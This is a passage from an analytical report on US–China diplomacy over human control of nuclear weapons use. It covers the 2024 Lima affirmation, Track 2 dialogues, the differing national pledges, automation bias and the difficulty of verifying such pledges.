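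Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists what Washington had approved for Taiwan since the November meeting:

- military electronics and support worth $300 million in December and $75 million in February;
- $2 billion in military financing, which Congress appropriated in April;
- $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target, in June.

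A State Department spokesman replied that tying nuclear talks to these sales "undermines strategic stability".

The Taiwan arms sales were probably only part of the reason for the suspension. China had left American proposals unanswered for months, so the sales may have given it grounds to formalise an existing reluctance. Kulacki also cites Chinese grievances over tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China. He describes an unofficial nuclear meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, where Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese team. One Chinese veteran of these meetings said afterwards that he had "lost heart". Senior officials received a summary of the Chinese experts' views, and Kulacki thinks these views are highly likely to have influenced the suspension.

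China did not suspend the AI dialogue, although no second meeting followed.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Lima, Peru. Donald Trump had won the American election 11 days earlier. According to the White House summary, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

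That sentence is in the middle of a paragraph about AI. The sentence before it mentions the Geneva talks and the UN resolutions, and states that the leaders want to address AI risks and make AI safer. The sentence after it calls for developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". Neither the American summary nor the main Chinese one mentions arms control.

The English text of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same nuclear sentence, also in the paragraph on AI, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". The summary leaves out the passages on AI risks, AI safety and military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry restored all three in a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Since both texts appeared on the same morning,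 the omission looks more like condensing than disagreement.

In all of these texts, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and only its placement shows that AI is the concern. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI". Its headline and first paragraph are about AI cooperation, and the nuclear promise comes second. The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

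### Why China may have agreed

In July, China had made further arms control consultations conditional on American respect for its core interests, but Washington was still arming Taiwan. If the nuclear promise had been presented as arms control, China would have looked as if it were returning to those consultations without the concession it had demanded. The presidents had started the AI dialogue separately, and China had never suspended it. In Lima, Xi named AI as one of the global challenges on which the two countries should cooperate. The promise also revealed nothing about China's arsenal, which the Americans had wanted to discuss in November 2023.

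This explanation is an inference, because Chinese officials have not said why they agreed. When reporters asked Sullivan what had changed, he referred them to Beijing. There is also some evidence against the explanation. At a summit on military AI in Seoul two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a document that also called for human control over nuclear weapons, so presenting the promise as an AI matter was not enough on that occasion. The narrower wording, the private negotiation with Washington, or Xi's wish for stable relations while the American presidency changed hands may have mattered as much.

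Sullivan explained the affirmation's purpose to reporters in Lima, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

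A reporter asked Sullivan whether he meant arms control. Sullivan distinguished arms control from nuclear risk reduction and said the affirmation was a step toward both risk reduction and AI safety. China publicly presented it only as an AI matter, so each government could describe it to suit its own policy.

Sullivan later told PBS that the agreement had taken nearly a year to negotiate. If so, officials were discussing it both before and after China suspended the nuclear consultations. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already intended, for its own reasons, to keep humans in charge. A year seems long for that alone, but neither government has released drafts that would show whether they also argued over the wording.

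### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

People outside government may deserve some of the credit for the Lima affirmation. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or online, funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

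In a Brookings webinar that month, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants said they had published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely. Early on, the teams exchanged memos on the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought these memos were among the most useful things they did. The memos made it harder for each side to believe that the other was rushing ahead without understanding the dangers, a belief that gives each side a reason to neglect safety itself.

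Jacquelyn Schneider, an American specialist in war games, wrote scenarios about accidents and escalation that did not reveal which country was at fault. This let participants discuss how to stop the escalation without having to defend their own governments. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One of the first scenarios involved nuclear use, and Schneider found that the group could discuss it.

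The teams also compiled glossaries of AI terms, partly because the P5 glossary of nuclear terms had shown that such work was possible. They wrote separate American and Chinese lists instead of agreeing on shared definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, said the aim was to find out why the two sides understood terms such as "meaningful human control" differently. Brookings (2024) published the first American list on 30 August.

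Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden who led the American team, said the presidents had "endorsed this principle" of human control, on which participants in the dialogue had already agreed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the stronger claim that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, credited the glossary's publication.

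Forrest's claim is the easiest to doubt. The glossary came out only 11 weeks before Lima, when, by Sullivan's account, the governments had been negotiating for months. Kahl's claim has better support. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts had therefore agreed on the principle, and it had been published in wording close to the official statement's, before the presidents announced it.

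But Washington did not need the dialogue for the idea, because an American commission had already proposed it in 2021. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably did so by making the principle familiar and acceptable in Beijing. Confirming that would require Chinese records or an official's account of what persuaded Xi, and neither is public.

Kulacki's account of the Shanghai meeting describes Chinese experts' views reaching senior officials, which makes such influence plausible. However, the account concerns a different dialogue, and in that case the experts' reports probably encouraged China to suspend official talks.

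### How much the promise was worth

It is easy to be sceptical of the promise, because it required neither country to change its forces or procedures, and neither offered a way to check it. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that either country would do what the promise ruled out. Biden had about two months left in office, and when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan conceded that the statement may sound like "low-hanging fruit".

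The main reply is that this was China's first statement of the kind, as reported by both MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a research body funded by Congress. Scharre's standard was low, but China had not met it in May.

Biden's departure also matters less than it first appears, because the United States had already made a broader pledge, which the Trump administration restated in 2026. The new commitment was China's, and Xi stayed in office. His public promise could give Chinese officials an argument against proposals to automate a launch decision. Tsinghua CISS has called it a "clear red line", which is fair for the decision to launch, but the promise draws no clear line for software that assesses an attack or recommends a response.

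Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) described the results of the official AI discussions as modest and the nuclear promise as their most significant advance. This is a reasonable judgement, although the promise was almost their only result.

### What followed in 2025

There is no public record of an official meeting in 2025 to build on the affirmation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary by a deputy director of Tsinghua's centre, dates the last official AI dialogue to May 2024. That left a gap of more than two years.

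In October 2025, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), found that neither the Trump administration's AI Action Plan nor China's Global AI Governance Action Plan mentioned AI in nuclear command. They thought that further steps were unlikely in the short term, and that it was unrealistic to expect either country to limit AI in nuclear command systems even if both kept the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima.

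The lapse of the AI dialogue complicates the argument that nuclear disputes endanger AI diplomacy. The AI talks had their own officials and agenda, and China's July 2024 suspension did not cover them, but they still stopped. Disagreement over export controls and the change of administration in Washington are more likely causes than any nuclear dispute.

The unofficial dialogue continued, and its American team added nine terms to its glossary in March 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI.

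## What the pledges of human control leave undefined

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, or at least of the decision to use them, but their wording differs. The table lists the main phrases chronologically. Most come from a survey by the Arms Control Association, and Strategic Simplicity quotes the 2026 Russian phrase.

| Country | Date | Key words | What they apply to |
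|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control" | Its nuclear weapons, "at all times" |
| France, United Kingdom and United States | August 2022 | "human control and involvement" | All critical actions in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, nearly unchanged in 2026 | a human "in the loop" | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
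| China, with the United States | November 2024 | "human control" | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | By April 2025 | "meaningful human control" | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| Russia | April 2025 | "humans should have control" | The operation of AI-based weapons in general |
| China | November 2025 | "under human control" | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India | February 2026 | "under human control" | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
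| Russia | 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |

Israel and North Korea have made no known pledge. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a promise to control them would be an admission. Pakistan has gone further than the table shows. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it endorsed a document that repeats the August 2022 wording. China, India and Russia have not endorsed that document.

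These texts leave open which decisions need a human, what that human must be able to do, whether a leader may give the order in advance, and which systems the promise covers.

### Which decisions need a human

The pledge between China and the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American, British and French pledge also covers the information and advice behind it. Even the wider wording omits some dangerous actions. For example, it would not cover software that automatically sent mobile missile launchers out of their bases whenever a warning arrived, because moving launchers neither uses nuclear weapons nor informs or executes a decision about their use. A rival watching by satellite might still take the movement for preparation to attack, so a crisis could escalate even if every government kept its pledge. Russia's phrase, "the field of nuclear weapons",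 is broad enough to cover such a system, and India's "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" may be too.

In February 2025, 30 specialists from government, research institutes and universities discussed the pledges at a workshop in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they found no agreed understanding of what the pledges mean in practice. They also heard that the United States already uses AI in early warning, mostly older software that follows programmed rules. Participants generally put early warning among the lower-risk uses and planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk ones, a distinction absent from the pledges.

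### What counts as control

"Control" could mean only that a person must approve an action, or it could also require that the person understand the basis for the action and have time to refuse. An officer with 30 seconds to respond to a recommendation can approve it but has little chance to examine it.

China's earlier statements suggest a different standard, that a human must be able to interrupt the system. In a 2021 paper to the United Nations, quoted by Saalman, China said that relevant weapon systems must be under human control and that efforts must be made to ensure "human suspension at any time", which describes a human on the loop. If China applied the same standard to nuclear weapons, a system that launched unless an officer cancelled it could count as under human control. Nothing shows that China reads its 2024 promise this way, but it has not defined "human control".

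The United States describes the human role differently for nuclear and conventional weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft that rule, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which wrongly suggests that someone supervises a weapon continuously until it hits its target. In October 2023, a State Department advisory board urged Washington to resist the phrase "human control" for much the same reason. Earlier that year, members of Congress had introduced a bill to deny funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control".

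None of the pledges in the table sets a minimum time for a decision or requires anyone to understand what the software has done. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, said in a submission printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what military AI produces. A requirement to understand the software might use similar wording.

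### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

Russia has explained in more detail than the other nuclear powers what it accepts as control. Its main statement, in the same United Nations report, is a reply dated 10 April 2025. Some accounts date it to December 2024, but that is when the General Assembly adopted the resolution Russia was answering. In it, Russia called it inappropriate to bring several Western terms into the discussion, including:

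- "meaningful human control";
- "forms and degrees of human involvement";
- "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

Russia argued that such notions generally have no legal bearing and only politicise the discussion. It had already made the same objection to "meaningful human control" in a paper on autonomous weapons.

Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and says that "direct control need not be the only option". Its list of acceptable methods includes making systems more reliable, limiting their targets and area of operation, testing them in realistic conditions, training operators and switching systems off. In the English version that Russia supplied, intervention may come from a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which could be a staffed command post or another machine.

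The objection has some merit. No treaty defines "meaningful", and the United States has its own doubts about the word "control" for conventional weapons. But Russia proposes an alternative looser than the terms it rejects. Reliability and testing are qualities of a well-built machine, so by this list a fully automatic weapon could count as under human control because engineers had tested it thoroughly and limited its targets. The paper discusses military AI in general and never mentions nuclear weapons, so it does not show that Russia would accept this for a nuclear launch.

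A year later Russia described its own nuclear practice as "decisive human involvement and judgment". "Involvement" and "judgement" both appear in phrases that Russia had called inappropriate in its 2025 paper, at least in its own English translation. Russia seems willing to use these words to describe what it does, but not to accept them as standards others could apply to it.

In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) repeated that each state should decide its own forms of control. It called "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective, although "increasing reliability" comes first in its own list of control methods. It also argued that discussing restrictions would be premature until states agree on a "basic language". This position is likely to cause delay, because Russia rejects the main terms that other governments have proposed.

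### Orders given in advance

A leader can also exercise control long before a crisis by deciding what others should do if an attack kills him or cuts him off. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders how to respond if the government no longer exists. Saalman notes that India announced in 2003 that it had reviewed and approved "alternative chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities". Both arrangements give authority to other people. The Soviet Perimeter system also used automatic sensors, which it combined with advance permission from the leadership and a few duty officers.

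North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" could equally mean that officers would carry out a standing order or that a machine would launch the strike.

None of the pledges mentions orders given in advance. The American promise of a human in the loop for "executing" a decision rules out a machine that fires by itself on an earlier order, but it allows an officer to carry one out. China's promise covers only the decision, and a government could argue that its leader made the decision when he signed the order. Russia said in its 2026 report that control over its nuclear weapons is centralised and "not transferred to anyone", but it was answering the charge that it had handed weapons to Belarus, not addressing whether a Russian duty officer may hold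 authority in advance.

Delegating to a person is different from delegating to a machine because a person can still refuse to launch, for instance if the evidence looks wrong. A promise that someone must confirm any launch at the time, using current information, would preserve that chance and be compatible with Britain's letters of last resort. Governments may be reluctant to give such detail, however, because an enemy that knew who held authority after an attack would know whom to target.

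### Systems outside nuclear command

Shanahan thinks the agreement on launch decisions distracts from a harder problem, which is that AI in and around nuclear command "may create false confidence in the information" that shapes leaders' understanding of a crisis. His examples include language models that help staff analyse a mission and the image-recognition software of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Neither belongs to the nuclear command system, so it is unclear whether the pledges cover them.

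The boundary of the nuclear system is hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and Shanahan points out that even thorough descriptions leave out the many conventional networks that feed these systems. AI may make the boundary less distinct. Kimball reports that in October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces welcomed AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads raise the same difficulty, because the United States promises "human control" for nuclear weapons and "human judgment" for conventional ones.

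Extending the pledges to every system that might influence a leader would cover most of a modern military, including software that nobody considers dangerous. Shanahan makes more practical proposals. He wants governments to study how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, and to require staff to disclose explicitly when they use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help, but a leader who knows that staff used AI for two reports would also need to know whether they used the same model.

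### Two alarms and one shared model

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an attack is under way in any given hour, and that a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks. In an hour without an attack, the sensor has a one-in-100,000 chance of giving a false alarm.

Over a million hours, the sensor would give about ten false alarms and detect about one real attack. So when it gives an alarm, the chance of an attack is about one in 11. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

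If a second sensor performed equally well and made its mistakes independently, both would give false alarms in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. If both gave an alarm, the chance of an attack would therefore be about 99.99%.

Suppose instead that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and that half of one sensor's false alarms also trigger the other. Both would then give a false alarm together about five times in a million hours, or once every 23 years. With roughly one real attack in the same million hours, the chance that an alarm from both sensors means an attack is about one in six, or 17%.

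| Share of one sensor's false alarms that also trigger the other | Chance of a real attack when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99.99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| All | 9% |

An officer who assumed that the sensors were independent would tell the president that an attack was almost certain, when the chance was only 17%. If the president then ordered a launch and officers carried it out, humans would have been in the loop throughout but badly misled. The American practice of seeking agreement between infrared satellites and radar protects against errors from the physics of one sensor, but much less against errors in software that both rely on. Using a separate model for each sensor would help, although two models trained on the same simulated attacks might still make some of the same mistakes.

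The workshop participants considered early warning a lower-risk use. That view is reasonable for rule-based software whose errors engineers can trace, but it would be harder to defend for a machine-learning model that processed data from both sensors.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. In a serious crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack in any given hour at one in 1,000. A single alarm would then raise the chance to 99%, and two alarms would raise it above 99% even with the shared model. The main danger in that case is an error in the starting estimate, which comes from the kind of intelligence that concerns Shanahan. If a mistaken AI summary had persuaded leaders that the chance was one in 1,000 when it was really one in a million, they would treat a single alarm as near proof of an attack, although the actual chance after the alarm would be only 9%.

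### Whether people question the machine

An officer who distrusts the software might catch such an error. Automation bias makes this less likely, but the experimental evidence comes mostly from settings far removed from nuclear command. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that earlier experiments tended to have small American samples and rarely dealt with military uses. Their own study tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

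Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to study each partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice. They were told the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

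Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Harder rounds made people more willing to switch, and those who had done better in practice were slightly less willing.

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single score. Those with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest scores. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on it more than no course would.

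These figures count switches after both right and wrong advice, so they are not error rates. Dropping a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The figures also miss people whose first answer already matched the advice, who had no reason to switch. The fall to 16% is the least certain part, because few participants had high scores, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

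Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. This is plausible for a simple visual task, but warning officers train for years and follow set procedures, and a president faces far higher stakes. The study therefore supports the claim that reliance on AI varies with the person's background and the task's difficulty, but it cannot show how often a human would stop a mistaken nuclear launch.

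Professionals can also rely too much on automation. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people who rely on machines eventually lose the skills needed to check them.

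### What Petrov's case can support

Stanislav Petrov, who disbelieved a Soviet satellite warning in 1983, is the usual example of a human who caught a machine's mistake. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, which drew on information the warning system did not have. In terms of the calculation above, he judged that a real attack would almost never involve so few missiles, so the alarm did little to raise the probability of an attack.

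Petrov's case shows that a human check can work, but not how often it does. He was one officer, and he is famous because he was right. His reasoning would have failed against a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership. He also had no authority to launch, and the superiors he reported to might have dismissed the alarm even if he had believed it.

Petrov's case also suggests that officers need information they can use to question a warning. He doubted the alarm because he could see that the system was reporting five missiles. An officer told only that an attack was 99% certain would have had less to question. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could also compare their screens with other sources. A pledge that guaranteed access to the original data, or to a source that the same software had not processed, would protect this kind of check better than one that guaranteed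 only a person's approval.

### The case for vague wording

A serious defence of leaving all this undefined is that precise terms might have prevented any agreement. China's behaviour gives this argument some support. It declined to endorse the wider wording of the Seoul document, then two months later accepted the short sentence agreed with Biden. Shanahan notes that the first draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI also included the wider wording, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. He does not explain the change, but it is consistent with a wish to attract more signatories.

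Secrecy is another reason for the broad wording. To specify which actions are critical, a government would have to describe parts of its command system, which could help an enemy plan an attack on it. Broad wording may also last longer. A rule written in 2022 around the software of the time might not have covered the AI agents that Shanahan now worries about, which can act across several systems without waiting for instructions.

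Vague wording has worked in nuclear talks before. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a sentence about missile defence that each side interpreted differently, and the negotiations continued. Their governments knew what they disagreed about, whereas governments today may not know whether they disagree about human control. An American official could believe that China has promised to keep humans in charge of assessing warnings, when it has promised only that a human will make the final decision. Such a mistake may do little harm in quiet times, but in a crisis it could lead each side to misjudge how the other will react to an alarm.

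The two governments could keep the sentence they agreed on and tell each other how they interpret it. Each could say whether a person sees the sensor data before hearing a recommendation, whether a system may act on an order given earlier, and whether its promise covers conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions. These answers would state principles without revealing procedures, though they would be hard to verify. Some governments and experts already favour such discussions. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers begin with shared terminology and confidence-building before they try to reach more ambitious agreements. Although Russia objects to Western terms, it lists a common understanding of definitions among the subjects it is willing to discuss.

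## Whether the pledges can be verified

Even if every nuclear-armed government defined human control in the same words, each would have to trust the others to comply. Limits on missiles can be checked because missiles are large enough for satellites to photograph and inspectors to count. Checking a pledge of human control would mean examining software and procedures inside the most secret system a nuclear-armed state has, and no government has offered to open that system to outsiders.

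### Counting missiles and inspecting code

Under New START, the United States and Russia monitored silos, submarine bases and airfields by satellite, and every missile had its own identification number. Inspectors visiting a base could pick a missile and count its warheads. Their hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design, but the inspectors could still count them.

Software is much harder to divide in this way. To find out whether an AI model could order a launch, an inspector has to learn what data the model receives, what commands it can send and who can override it, which an attacker would also want to know.

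Even if a state let inspectors read its code, they could not be sure it was keeping its pledge. Suppose Russia showed American inspectors its launch software, and they found that an officer had to confirm every order. Russian engineers could install a different version that night. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved code, which changes if anyone alters the program, and check it on later visits. But they could check only the computers they saw. Software is easy to copy, and another version could be running in a bunker they did not know about. A single switch might also turn a system that advises into one that acts. The Soviet Perimeter system needed a preliminary command from the leadership before it would do anything, so an inspector who visited before that command was given would have found people in control.

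*AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a narrower kind of inspection. Inspectors would examine limited parts of a system's software to check whether it contains any AI that could control a regulated function, such as firing. This might work for a drone. For nuclear command, inspectors could confirm that one launch post needs a human, but not that the state has no other way to launch.

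Even limited access would be dangerous for the inspected state. American nuclear command is moving from analogue to digital equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) reports that this brings "unprecedented vulnerabilities" along with more speed and resilience. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, ran war games with two colleagues in which some teams could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command network, and many of them did. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so these percentages are a poor guide to what leaders would do, but they help explain why no commander would want a rival's engineers to read the command system's code.

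### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the risk of revealing too much to inspectors has prevented many kinds of arms agreement. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals that agreed to arm less could share the savings. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they seldom do, is not enough, because a government could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect everything. But inspectors would then learn more than whether their hosts were cheating. Monitoring has to be strong enough to catch violations without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

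In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period, the secret effort costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding, at which point everyone knows about the weapon. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. Let *G* be what the builder gains by getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the builder complies if:

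(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the builder can expect to lose because the weapon becomes known or because the watching state detects the effort first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises *τ* and makes compliance more attractive, so an agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring. But opening up to inspectors also improves the watching state's prospects in a war or arms race, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

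Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which they could monitor through espionage, but not their armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. The SALT I agreement of 1972 became possible once the superpowers could monitor missiles without each other's help. The INF Treaty of 1987 required inspections, which the two governments accepted after coming to see them as less of a threat to their security.

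Iraq shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. By the same logic, a Russian or Chinese refusal to show launch software would not be evidence that a machine controls the launch.

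According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian technology and kept in the same places as other secrets. Launch software has all of these traits. They predict, in a related example, that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

The first obstacle may be unwillingness to make a deal rather than verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be willing in principle to make a deal before they can argue about how to enforce it, and finds that they do not seem willing today. Russia's rejection of the American offer of talks in 2023 fits that view, since the two governments never got as far as discussing inspections.

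### How likely detection has to be

A calculation with invented figures, simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 1 by cheating undetected but, if caught, loses that gain and suffers a penalty of 4. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) − 4*p* on average, which is zero when *p* is 20%. Above that threshold, a state that cheats loses on average. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

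| Situation | Gain from undetected cheating | Cost of being caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temptation | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Much stronger temptation, as in a crisis | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Ordinary temptation but a weak response | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Nothing to gain | 0 | 4 | None |

A violation could realistically draw only a weak response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government seldom takes serious action over an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

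Coe and Vaynman call the case where a state has nothing to gain from arming "uninteresting" and set it aside, because such a state needs no agreement to stop it. Yet supporters of the nuclear pledge see automated launch in roughly this way. If no government wants a machine to decide, the pledge needs no monitoring to deter violations. Monitoring could still reassure a rival that doubts the temptation is zero.

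### Whether a state could gain from automating launch

Most governments probably do not want automated launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and that they fully control, and that leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis. He says some governments might feel differently. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have reason to fear that an enemy could destroy their forces before they could use them, and an autocrat who distrusts his officers might prefer a machine that cannot disobey him.

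Automation might also make threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer might frighten an opponent more, because fear of retaliation would not prevent the launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in the three British experiments on which they based their warning about automated threats.

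Their scenario was set during a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed the order in both versions. In the second, they had also confirmed that the system was on.

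In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 10.9%). Even so, 42% to 47% of participants supported defying it, depending on the version.

In that experiment, participants who read about the automated threat were told outright that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. For the second experiment, in February 2024, the researchers removed this line and its counterpart in the other version and recruited about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

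In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. They were more willing to back down from the automated threat, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down to a machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

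These results suggest that automation could sometimes be beneficial, although the benefit looks modest and inconsistent. Explicit threats were effective even without automation. *Out of the Loop* reports that public support for military action was 54% after a vaguer warning and 45% after Putin explicitly threatened nuclear use, counting automated and ordinary threats together. The experiments also measured how the targets of a threat respond, not whether leaders would accept the risk of making one. Participants knew that the automated system was real and switched on, whereas an actual government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. It could not inspect the software to confirm an automated threat, just as it could not do so to confirm a pledge.

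A government that used automation to coerce an adversary would have to announce that it had broken its pledge, because an automated threat works only if the other side knows about it. Monitoring matters more for secret systems built to guarantee retaliation or to bypass unreliable officers.

Whether a state has anything to gain by breaking the pledge therefore depends on the state and on the pledge's wording. The United States has almost no reason to automate the launch decision, but a government with more vulnerable forces has some, and that reason could quickly become stronger in a crisis. Every nuclear-armed state could benefit from faster analysis of warnings and intelligence, so all of them would be tempted to break a pledge that also covers "informing" the decision. Such a pledge would need more monitoring than the promise China made in Lima, and the monitoring would require more access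 to secret systems.

### What partial measures would reveal

Several proposals would give governments some information about each other's practices without opening up their command systems.

The most modest proposal is to exchange views on doctrine and procedure. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on each country's principles for human control. A government would explain how it interprets its own pledge without revealing how its equipment works, and it could lie. Such talks are therefore better for clearing up misunderstandings than for detecting violations.

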